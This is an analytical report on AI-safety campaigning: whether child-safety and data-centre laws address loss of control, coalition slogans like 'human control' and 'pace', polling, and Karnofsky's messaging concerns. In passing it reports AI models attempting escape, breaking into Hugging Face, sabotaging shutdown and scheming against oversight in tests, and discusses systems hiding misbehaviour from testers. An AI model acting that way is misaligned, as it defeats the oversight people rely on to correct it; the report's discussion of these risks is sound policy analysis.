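The four measures would not carry over equally well. An employee who can safely report that her company ignored a suicidal teenager can probably also report that it ignored a model's attempts to escape. Liability carries over less well because it makes a company pay after the harm, and after human extinction nobody would be left to collect damages. Whether testing and audits carry over depends on what the testers look for.

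### What three laws would do about loss of control

Three possible AI policies are a limit on data centres, a child-safety rule and a duty to test frontier models, the most capable AI systems at any given time.

A local limit on data centres would do very little about loss of control. Developers can build elsewhere. One withdrew a project in Matthews, North Carolina, and proposed a similar one about a hundred miles away. Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that if a state banned data centres for a year, AI progress would slow by about 5 to 10 hours. The delay would be even shorter if companies built some of the blocked centres in another state. Masley adds that companies train frontier models at perhaps a dozen sites and that he knows of no local block that has affected one. Most limits would therefore make AI slower and more expensive to use while the training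 of dangerous models continued. Limits that scattered computing across smaller buildings would also make that training harder to monitor.

A national limit could do more. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a federal ban on new data centres until Congress passes laws to make AI safe, share its economic gains and protect people from higher bills. Their bill includes broad export controls to stop development from moving abroad. Masley accepts that a national moratorium with strict export controls might be good policy. But Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* says the bill has virtually no chance of becoming law, and criticises it for not defining "safe" or discussing how to reach an international treaty.

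The effect of a child-safety rule depends on how legislators write it. An age limit for AI companions could protect children but would do nothing about loss of control. A duty to test chatbots before release would at least create inspectors, reporting channels and a legal power to demand information. But the inspectors would check how a chatbot responds to a distressed teenager, not whether a model tries to copy itself or avoid being shut down. They would also see only products intended for public release, but a system could escape control while the company was still using it internally.

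A duty to test frontier models would address the danger directly, provided it covered internal use and someone had the power to halt development after a bad result. Without that power, the test would only produce a warning. Poor drafting can weaken even a well-aimed rule. The EU's AI Act requires developers of such models to report serious incidents, yet OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason.

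The third premise therefore holds only for some rules, and campaigners would have to ask for those rules by name. Trippenbach and colleagues admit this, warning that a campaign could stall at age restrictions or parental controls that calm the public without giving regulators wider powers.

### The Online Safety Act as a precedent

Some advocates cite Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 as evidence that a narrow harm can lead to a broad law. Molly Russell died in 2017, aged fourteen, after seeing a lot of material about suicide and self-harm online. Her father's campaign helped shift attention from one family's loss to how platforms are designed. The resulting Act covers many kinds of illegal content as well as children's safety, and gives Ofcom the power to enforce its rules.

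CNA's *UK regulator orders tougher action on child abuse material* reports that Ofcom announced tighter duties on child sexual abuse material and grooming in November 2026. At the time, the government was also preparing to ban under-16s from social media.

AI chatbots were a harder test. People used Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to make sexualised fake images of women and children. Ofcom then admitted that limits in the Act left it without the power to deal with the chatbot, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*. DW reported that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised to close what he called a legal loophole. In Parallel Parliament's record of the *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), the government said a new power would remove any ambiguity about services like Grok. The bill became law on 29 April and also gives platforms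 48 hours after a report to remove intimate images shared without consent, as summarised in MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). In late November, Ofcom still described stronger regulation of chatbots under the Act as something the government planned.

This supports part of the bridging argument. Britain already had a law and a regulator, so ministers could extend them instead of designing a new system. But they needed new legislation even for sexual images of children, which are very close to the Act's original purpose. Loss of control is much further from that purpose, and in autumn 2026 British lawmakers who feared superintelligence were asking for a separate law.

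The Act was also slow. Its child-safety duties took effect in July 2025, eight years after Molly Russell's death. *Ofcom finds no significant change for children* (2026), from the partisan outlet Rebel News, reports that Ofcom found no significant change in the share of children who encountered harmful material over the next nine months. That period ended before Ofcom put pressure on five large platforms, so the finding may understate what the Act can do. Still, a route this slow is of little use to a campaigner who thinks an AI catastrophe could begin within a few years.

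### The charge of bait and switch

Suppose a mother joins a campaign to protect her son from chatbots, and its leaders later use her name to lobby for a treaty on superintelligence. She could fairly complain of bait and switch if they had hidden that aim from her. Critics already suspect campaigners of choosing messages for their effect. gu-log's *Andrew Ng Dissects the 'Anti-AI Coalition'* (2026) is a second-hand summary of a thread by Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur. Ng cites a large British study that tested how well different messages against AI persuaded the public. Messages about extinction failed, while those about AI-enabled warfare, the environment, job loss and child safety did well. The summary compares the study to a technology company's growth team testing which message wins the most customers.

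Campaigners can deceive people about the facts as well as about their motives. Masley objects most strongly to recruiting people with claims the recruiter knows are false, such as that data centres are destroying local water supplies. He argues that societies will have to debate strange and uncertain predictions about AI, and that they can only do so if people trust each other on simple facts. He knows of no AI safety group that uses such claims, and he doesn't want anyone to shun people who believed them.

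Anton Leicht warned in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that suspicion could also damage genuine concern. Earlier that year, 99 US senators had voted against a proposal to block state AI laws, and he thinks popular opposition mattered because politicians believed it was spontaneous. If they had been able to trace it to safety funders, they might have dismissed it as astroturfing, a paid campaign that imitates a grassroots one.

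Defenders reply that the concerns are connected, so there is no switch. McCoy says people who worry about immediate problems may well believe in the larger danger too. Transformer presents loss of control as a natural extension of job displacement and concentrated power. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit on AI risk, says that extinction is his main concern and that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". His openness answers the charge of hidden motives, but his metaphor is less reassuring for the mother, because it treats her son's safety as a way to get people to care about extinction.

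One of Transformer's readers gave a better answer, suggesting that safety advocates make real trades with the populist left. The reader thinks people believe Sanders about extinction partly because he also takes up environmental concerns that safety advocates consider unimportant. This suggests that a fair test for a campaigner is whether she would still want the child-safety law if it did nothing to prevent extinction. If she would, and she is open about her other aim, the mother has no reason to feel cheated. The trade becomes dishonest if the campaigner has to repeat claims about water that she knows are wrong.

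### Winning the wrong laws

An honest campaign could still lead to a useless law. Leicht argues that vague public demand lets politicians respond to "people want AI regulation" with measures that do nothing for safety. Movements also find it hard to change their demands, because members see a change as betrayal. In AI policy, however, the useful demands keep changing. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023, would have been stuck with an unworkable demand by the time Leicht wrote.

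He also expects larger interests to take over. Transformer calls safety "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI, because environmental and labour groups have bigger lobbies and more members. At the announcement of the moratorium bill, Sanders talked about extinction at length, while Ocasio-Cortez used "existential" to describe deepfakes, immigration enforcement and electricity costs.

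Masley worries that a politician who backs a data-centre ban will get credit for being tough on AI, and that a bill on frontier models will then look unnecessary. Some on the left also have doubts about moratoria. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) argues that they will not bring the democratic oversight AI needs.

The laws can even conflict. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a federal bill on frontier safety that would, for three years, override state laws on the development of AI models. Critics fear that it would also override some child-safety laws without adequately replacing them. Parents and people who fear extinction could then lobby against each other.

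McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. If safety advocates stay away, their concerns will be left out. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, criticises the moratorium bill but thinks populism may still be the only way to get existential risk considered, because strong rules designed by experts are unlikely in the current political climate. Both arguments are reasons to take part, but neither is evidence that advocates would have enough influence to change the laws that pass.

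Leicht's alternative is closer to Trippenbach and colleagues' position than his title suggests. He recommends narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material, and he would welcome similar groups for workers and artists. Like Trippenbach and colleagues, he opposes building a public movement narrowly focused on AI safety. But they want campaigners to present each harm as evidence that AI needs systemic rules, while Leicht would leave the groups separate and seek their support one policy fight at a time.

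## Asking that humans stay in control

People who disagree about the danger of AI can still ask for the same safeguard. A researcher who fears extinction, a warehouse worker who fears for her job and a pastor who distrusts technology companies can all demand that humans keep control of AI. Campaigners also ask for guardrails (limits on what companies may build or what AI systems may do), for tests before release, and for companies to pace development. These demands are not a bait and switch as long as campaigners and their supporters mean the same thing by them.

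### The Statement on Superintelligence

The strictest well-known demand of this kind is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence. They want the ban to stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in".

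By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō. Among the signatories, the Future of Life Institute lists eight Nobel laureates, the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and seven former members of Congress. It also lists Steve Bannon, a strategist in Donald Trump's first White House, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that Prince Harry and his wife Meghan had signed too. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

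A note above the text lists many reasons to sign, including economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties, national security and extinction. Unlike the 2023 statement, this one names a policy.

How much the policy would change what AI companies do now depends on how close superintelligence is. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reads it roughly as a rule against any step with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence under present conditions. On that reading, someone who expects superintelligence next year would want the leading companies to stop training larger models now, while someone who expects it in 2060 could sign without wanting any company to change its plans. The signatories also left open who would judge whether scientists agree, and whether 55% in a referendum would count as strong buy-in.

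### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published a letter, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, with a much milder demand. They write that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it, but no company or country wants to slow down alone. The signatories therefore ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that are "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

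The letter soon had 1,224 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Most employees at the two companies did not sign. In an early count, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff and 3.3% of OpenAI's had signed, though thezvi notes that the best-known figures signed at a much higher rate.

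Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, welcomed the letter but called "pace" a "weasel-word". He also objected to the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspected that readers would think of incidents like one that month, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models, while signatories could privately mean AI that replaces humanity. He would have preferred the letter to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control.

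According to thezvi, the ambiguity is deliberate and lets people sign if they agree that preparation is necessary, whatever they think of the danger. thezvi agrees with Soares's sentence but thinks the word "stop" would have put off many signatories. Nobody circulated Soares's version, so we can only guess how many. The studies of online discussions described earlier did not find that people reliably agreed more with vaguer statements. But an employee who signs a letter about her own industry has more to lose than an anonymous voter on a website, and may care more about a single word.

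The news coverage did not fully preserve the careful wording. CNN's Gold reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up. Yet Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Many people probably heard an implied claim that the signatories had taken care to avoid.

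The signatories did not agree among themselves either, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. Their public comments, which akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied from the letter's website, pull in several directions:

- Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks that survival depends on a coordinated slowdown.
- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet.
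- Danny Sawyer of Google fears that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.
- Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance.
- Grace Atwood of Anthropic writes that slowing down does not mean less research, only that companies should direct more of it towards safety.

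Gao and Atwood cannot both get what they want from the word "pace", since her version would let the race continue at full speed.

The phrase took on a more urgent meaning in September, when the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called on the laboratories to work together to pace development, in a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). They thought this coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They were asking companies to act, whereas the July letter had asked the government to prepare.

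### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

The Future of Life Institute has also built a coalition around human control. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported that in March 2026 unions, faith groups, progressives and Bannon announced a declaration of 34 principles, which begin with "keeping humans in charge". A draft of the institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls human control "non-negotiable" and adds that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". A company board that chose to delegate all its research to AI would satisfy that sentence. The next principle is stricter and requires that humans be able to understand and override AI systems. But signatories only had to agree with the "spirit" of the principles.

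On 15 September, nearly 300 people filled a Washington ballroom for the institute's Pro-Human Assembly. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that they included Hollywood actors, religious leaders and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Sanders spoke about AI escaping human control, Bannon spoke straight after him, and both attacked the power of the technology companies. Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie", according to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026).

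Sanders and Bannon disagreed about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology and to remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also thought Congress would take too long to pass a law and called for executive action. Earlier in the year, the institute's head of communications had told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Bannon and Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". They shared a slogan, but Sanders's treaty depends on cooperation with the Chinese government, which Bannon wants to isolate.

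Sanders already had a bill in preparation. He and Representative Greg Casar had announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, and at the assembly he said he would introduce it the following week. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* sets out three main measures:

- a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence
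- a pause on advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a process for reviewing models
- a US policy of seeking international agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere.

A company that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and a person up to 20 years in prison.

With penalties like these, the definition matters. The Statement on Superintelligence concerns AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some chatbots on sale in 2026 already qualify. People who signed the Statement to prevent a future machine might not expect a ban on the assistants they use at work.

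The word "guardrails" is even vaguer. Sanders accused AI executives of funding campaigns against candidates who want "serious guardrails". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also supports guardrails, but thinks companies, not Congress, should police safety. Trump wrote that the only guardrails AI needs are "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Senator Chris Van Hollen made a more specific demand, for mandatory safeguards and "a comprehensive testing regime", as Common Dreams reports, but it still leaves open who would run the tests.

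### What two polls found

In a 2026 poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, about eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64% also thought AI was developing too fast, and 27% thought the speed was about right. The newspaper does not give the sample size, the interview dates or the full questions, so small differences between these figures deserve little weight.

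Respondents could call several goals very important, and they did. About as many said it was very important for the government to protect workers as to keep humans in control. Most said the same about limiting environmental harm and growing the economy, and slightly fewer than half about competing with China. The result shows wide agreement that humans should stay in control, but not whether people would choose this over another goal or what they would give up for it.

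One respondent, a Minnesota truck driver named Ron Theusch, was most concerned about people losing their jobs, including his own. He imagined driverless trucks running on the motorway day and night. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, a film in which machines turn on humanity. A driverless truck that obeyed its owner perfectly would be under human control in an engineer's sense, but it would still put Theusch out of work.

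The second poll asked about a remedy as well as a danger. Public First, a research firm in London, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives these results, though not the questions word for word:

| Risk that AI destroys humanity | Share | Development of more advanced AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | Pause | 48% |
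| Significant | 20% | Continue | 31% |
| Moderate | 26% | Don't know | 22% |

Across the three levels, 63% of the sample saw a moderate risk or worse. Even if every supporter of a pause came from that group, at least 15% of the sample saw such a risk and did not choose a pause. Some of them were probably undecided, and others may have expected a pause to fail or to help China. Support for a pause was higher on the left (58%) than on the right (44%).

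The 63% is also weaker evidence than it looks. A "moderate" risk might mean 30% to one respondent and 1% to another, but Politico's summary, as quoted by Common Dreams, describes the whole 63% as believing that AI "could destroy humanity one day". The interviews also took place while current and former Anthropic employees were making headlines with warnings that AI could kill everyone, which may have raised the figure.

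Support for limits can stay high when pollsters mention a drawback. YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans in September 2023 for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. According to Vox, 67% would restrict how powerful AI models can become even at the risk of American companies falling behind China, and 14% disagreed. That is better evidence of support for a policy than the AP-NORC figure, although it is older, and "restrict" could mean anything from a licence to a ban.

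### What "pace" and "control" would require

The four people below could all accept the sentence "We should pace AI development and keep AI under human control." Their entries draw on the public positions of Altman, Bannon and Sanders where these apply. The union member's entries are an informed guess.

| | "Pace" requires | "Control" requires |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory head | Tools for slowing all companies together, for use if necessary | Staff who can monitor, correct and shut down the company's models |
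| Union member | Employers who introduce AI only after agreeing terms with workers | A person who decides on hiring, pay and dismissal, and a say for workers in what employers automate |
| National-security conservative | A block on chips for China, and no American slowdown while China continues | American command of the most powerful systems |
| Supporter of a ban | An immediate end to the training of more capable models | A prohibition on any system too capable to control |

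The laboratory head and the supporter of a ban disagree mainly about whether engineers can make very capable AI controllable. He thinks they can, so he tests his models and carries on. She thinks nobody knows how, so the only way to stay in control is not to build such AI. Evidence could in principle settle this dispute, but a slogan they both accept doesn't help produce that evidence.

The union member instead asks which humans should be in control. If a manager can switch off the software that replaced a clerk, the manager has control but the clerk does not. The conservative wants Americans to be in control. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent giving this camp's answer to a pause, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," and adding that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Laboratory heads also worry about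 rivals, which is why Anthropic's June proposal was for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reported.

The measure of ambiguity from the start of this report, 4x(1 − x), can put a rough number on the problem. Suppose the rule is that AI must stay under human control, and the four people judge three invented cases:

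1. A firm replaces its call-centre staff with AI that its managers can switch off. Only the union member thinks the rule prohibits this, so x is 0.25 and the disagreement is 0.75.
2. A company trains its most capable model yet after the previous one passed its safety tests. Only the supporter of a ban objects, so the disagreement is again 0.75.
3. A company lets AI systems design their successors and nobody checks the work. All four probably object, so the disagreement is 0.

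The average is 0.5, halfway between complete agreement and an even split. The separate results are more useful to a campaigner than the average, because the four could oppose the third case together.

### When partial agreement is enough

In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a free-market conservative who had fought Sanders over health care and climate policy is surprised to share almost all of Sanders's fears about AI. He recalls wondering "Act how?" when he read that Congress "must act now."

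Defenders of broad demands reply that a coalition can act before its members have a complete answer. A good example is the US Senate's vote of July 2025 against blocking state AI laws. Demand Progress (2025), an American campaign group, had led more than 140 organisations in opposing the proposal, and its campaigns prompted over 100,000 people to contact Congress. The organisations only had to agree that the proposal should be defeated, and could leave for later any argument about what the states should do with their powers.

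Partial agreement is enough when a single action fits each partner's interpretation of the message and leaves their other disputes open. Work on the tools requested in the July letter comes close to meeting this condition. A laboratory head could hold the tools in reserve, a supporter of a ban could press for their immediate use, and a conservative could want them for checking whether China was cheating. Limits on chip exports might also qualify, since Sanders's bill includes export controls and Bannon wants to stop the sales altogether. Both men could support the same export bill and disagree later if Sanders offered to relax the limits in exchange for a treaty.

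The argument fails when people can't act without settling the dispute. A law against superintelligence has to define it, and a treaty with China requires a government willing to sign it. Legislators have to make those choices however "human control" is worded.

A broad demand is also easy to satisfy with weak measures. If a coalition asks only for guardrails, Johnson can offer checks that the companies run themselves, and the members who wanted binding law have no agreed text to cite when rejecting the offer. Work on pacing tools carries a similar risk for anyone who wants a ban, because a government could fund it for years while the companies kept training larger models.

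## Preferring full explanation to short messages

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks that people who accept a short warning about AI may push in the opposite direction from the one campaigners want. In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023), he asks people who fear advanced AI to explain the danger in as much detail as they can, and not to spread some popular messages without that explanation. Campaigners who ask for human control, by contrast, assume that people who accept their message will push in roughly the direction they want.

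Karnofsky wants listeners to be able to "maintain a reasonable position in a detailed back-and-forth". Someone who nods at "AI safety is important" or likes a post about it has not met this standard. He also thinks it is not enough to spread the most relatable version of each idea, such as "AI systems could harm society", because some of the less intuitive details are crucial. Because he cares more about correct understanding than about agreement, he prefers repeated conversations with people who know the speaker to viral posts, though he accepts that a few skilled communicators might get subtle ideas across in such posts.

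One reader agreed with most of this but objected to Karnofsky's scorn for "hyper-simplified" messages. The reader agreed that simplifying by cutting whatever is hard is risky, but thought that finding the key points and putting them in plain words could make public discussion more accurate. People who can't follow the technical papers, the reader argued, tend to cite experts instead or get the argument wrong.

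### How a warning becomes a reason to race

Karnofsky imagines someone trying to persuade a friend to care about AI risk.

1. The speaker wants the friend to accept that AI could become enormously powerful within their lifetimes, and that building it too quickly could be dangerous.
2. The friend won't care about the danger unless he believes in the power, so the speaker starts with the power.
3. The power is also easier to understand, so the friend accepts it before he has grasped the danger.
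4. He concludes that people or countries he likes must build powerful AI first, and he goes off to help them.

The friend has missed the possibility that AI could turn on the people who build it. If AI were like a fighter jet, which its owner controls, he would have good reason to want his own side to get it first.

Karnofsky calls the friend's way of thinking the competition frame and contrasts it with the caution frame.

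| | Caution frame | Competition frame |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Could a race make everyone lose? | Who will build powerful AI first? |
| What people fear | AI defeats humanity, or people racing for power lock in their own values | The wrong country or company makes the crucial decisions |
| What they want for AI development | Less haste, with shared standards and monitoring | Faster progress by developers they trust |
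| What they want from foreign policy | Trust and cooperation between major powers | Often a harder line against rivals |

Karnofsky sees some merit in both frames, since it matters who controls a powerful technology. He fears that people will give competition too much weight because it is easier to understand. He especially worries about national-security officials, who he thinks are preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries and less interested in dangers that threaten every country at once. He says he has seen the friend's reaction several times but gives no examples that readers could check.

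### Which messages he would spread

Karnofsky would rather people did not spread two kinds of message in isolation. The first is that AI will be hugely important, perhaps soon, which conveys its power but not its danger. The second is that AI is dangerous, either without explaining how or mentioning only the risks that are easy to understand. This can prompt the same reaction as the first, because people tend to assume that anything so dangerous must also be powerful.

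He would be glad to see six other ideas spread:

- Misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, could come into conflict with all humans.
- AI systems could behave deceptively, so evidence that they are safe might be misleading.
- Developers should demonstrate that a system is safe before they deploy it.
- Research on aligning AI with human intentions is valuable work that deserves respect.
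- Companies and other institutions may have to act in unusual ways, for example by putting humanity's interests above their shareholders'.
- Humanity is not ready for what advanced AI could bring.

The idea about misaligned AI is the most direct answer to the friend, because building AI first is no protection against a system that could kill its own builders. Some of the other ideas would not stop him, and a minister who heard that her country was not ready might decide to prepare by spending more on AI.

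Length matters less here than one might expect. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" has only six words, but "anyone" rules out the friend's conclusion. The 2023 statement that compares AI with nuclear war is easier to reconcile with his conclusion, because the United States built the atomic bomb partly out of fear that Germany would get it first. But both messages fail Karnofsky's wider standard. For example, a listener who had heard only the book's title could not explain why everyone would die.

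### Relaxing too early

Karnofsky's other main worry is that people who understand the danger poorly will relax too soon. For example, AI systems might cause some incidents that alarm the public. Developers might then train their systems to stop the unwanted behaviour, and as incidents became rarer, people might decide the problem was solved. But the training may have taught the systems to misbehave only when nobody would notice, or when humans could no longer stop them.

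He compares this to the case of Lance Armstrong, a cyclist who seemed unusually clean while his sport was cracking down on drugs, but who had hidden his drug use unusually well. He also mentions King Lear, who had to judge from his daughters' behavior while he held power how they would treat him once they held it. A company faces a similar difficulty when it tests an AI system that is under human control.

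In 2023 Karnofsky wrote that AI systems did not yet really deceive people in this way. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) cites more recent controlled tests in which frontier models sabotaged shutdown instructions and schemed against oversight. These results make his worry more plausible, but researchers caught the behaviour in those tests, and he is most afraid of the period when tests find nothing.

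Campaigns that start from present harms seem especially exposed to this problem. A mother who joined one because of a suicide linked to a chatbot might relax once companies stopped their chatbots from encouraging self-harm, even though the danger of losing control of AI would remain. However, Karnofsky is making a prediction and gives no data on how public concern changes as failures become rarer.

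### Evidence on the race reaction

A direct test of the race reaction would be a randomised trial of a general warning that AI is powerful and dangerous, with a question about whether people want their country to build AI first. The closest experiment is several years old and tested a different warning. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019, describes a survey in which researchers told all respondents that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. They then randomly assigned some people to read one of three short news articles:

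- a national-security official called for heavy investment to stay ahead of China
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and spoke of using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant losing some American advantages. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%.

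That warning made people less keen to race. But the article presented the race itself as the danger, so it is the kind of caution-frame message Karnofsky would like to see. He worries about vaguer warnings, which GovAI did not test. Everyone had already read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment also can't show how that claim affected their views. The Hawking article gave a similar warning but had little effect, so campaigners shouldn't assume that every caution-frame message works.

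A much smaller pilot, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, points in the same direction. With a scenario about an AI-driven national conflict, the estimated chance that the United States and China would at some point both pause AI development rose from 13% to 19%. Participants were predicting what governments would do, not stating their own preferences, and a six-point change among 42 people could easily be due to chance.

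Talk of China may do more than talk of danger to push people towards racing. *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States* describes an experiment, not about AI, in which messages about a threat from China made both Democrats and Republicans favour a more assertive foreign policy. Something similar may happen in China. In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu found that reminding Chinese internet users of competition with the United States over AI, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies, made them more willing to share their personal data. Giving up some privacy is very different from giving up safety tests, but in both cases people accept less protection because they are thinking about a rival.

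### What voters say about beating China

In polls, most voters put safety above beating China. One might expect the reverse by now if warnings commonly made people want to race. In the 2023 poll reported by Vox, the AI Policy Institute put the argument "better us than China" to Americans in five different questions, and most rejected it each time. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead as a result.

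The preference for safety extends beyond the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries, including the United States and China, in which people compared packages of AI policies. They generally favoured safety over innovation, and international rules over national ones.

But an earlier Change Research survey, as Swartz notes, also found majority support for keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development. In the June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, about three in four people in each party wanted to keep AI from American adversaries, and more than eight in ten said that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. Many voters evidently care about both competition and caution, and choose caution when a pollster makes them choose, but a person who hears a warning outside a survey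 has no pollster to point out the trade-off.

One survey result seems to fit Karnofsky's story better. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that people who felt more familiar with AI also considered American leadership in it more important, even after controlling for age, sex and education. One would expect this if people learn about AI's power before its dangers. However, RAND asked about familiarity with applications such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars, not with warnings about AI. Enthusiasts may be more likely both to use AI and to want their country to lead in it.

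Americans are also more likely to think that their country is behind in the AI race than ahead. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 36% said China was more advanced in AI and 12% said the United States was. This could matter because falling behind led to less safe development in a laboratory game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Voters don't build AI, but a government that shares their impression might accept more risk to catch up.

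### How officials answered the warnings of September 2026

Donald Trump's statements in September 2026 look at first like the reaction Karnofsky predicted. Dario Amodei had called for slower AI development, with support from Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Within two days, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He later wrote that China would benefit most from a US slowdown, and alleged a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres (NDTV Profit, *'Traitors, Beware': Trump Blasts AI Critics, Dismisses Anthropic CEO's Call For Slowdown*).

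But Trump did not reason like Karnofsky's friend, who goes wrong because he takes AI seriously but has heard only half of the argument. Trump had heard the warning and dismissed it. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*, he said that "negative forces" were exaggerating risks that might never materialise. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes his refusal to his view of AI as a contest with China. His administration had already announced a race for "global dominance" in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, more than a year before this exchange, so Amodei's warning prompted him to repeat that view but did not give it to him.

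Warnings about AI are at most one of several sources of the race story. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a mix of sincere believers and people who want government contracts, looser regulation or returns on their investments. It quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who says it is an open secret in Washington that you can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it.

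The competition frame gives officials a reason to put off almost any limit. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the result the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments say they support responsible AI but delay or weaken concrete rules because each wants to lead. The frame could also create the race it describes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the story of a race becomes widely accepted.

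This evidence gives little support to the claim that warnings make ordinary listeners favor racing to build AI, though no experiment has tested the vague warning that Karnofsky fears most. Politicians, however, do answer warnings by pointing to China, so a campaigner who speaks to them should have a reply ready.

### Paying for one-liners

In 2022, a year before Karnofsky's essay, the *$20K in Prizes AI Safety Arguments Competition* took nearly the opposite approach. It invited paragraphs, and one-liners of 25 words or fewer, that would convince policymakers, technology executives or machine-learning researchers that AI risk is real and important. The organisers promised to judge entries on effectiveness and "epistemic soundness", meaning whether the reasoning and evidence hold up, and ruled out misleading arguments.

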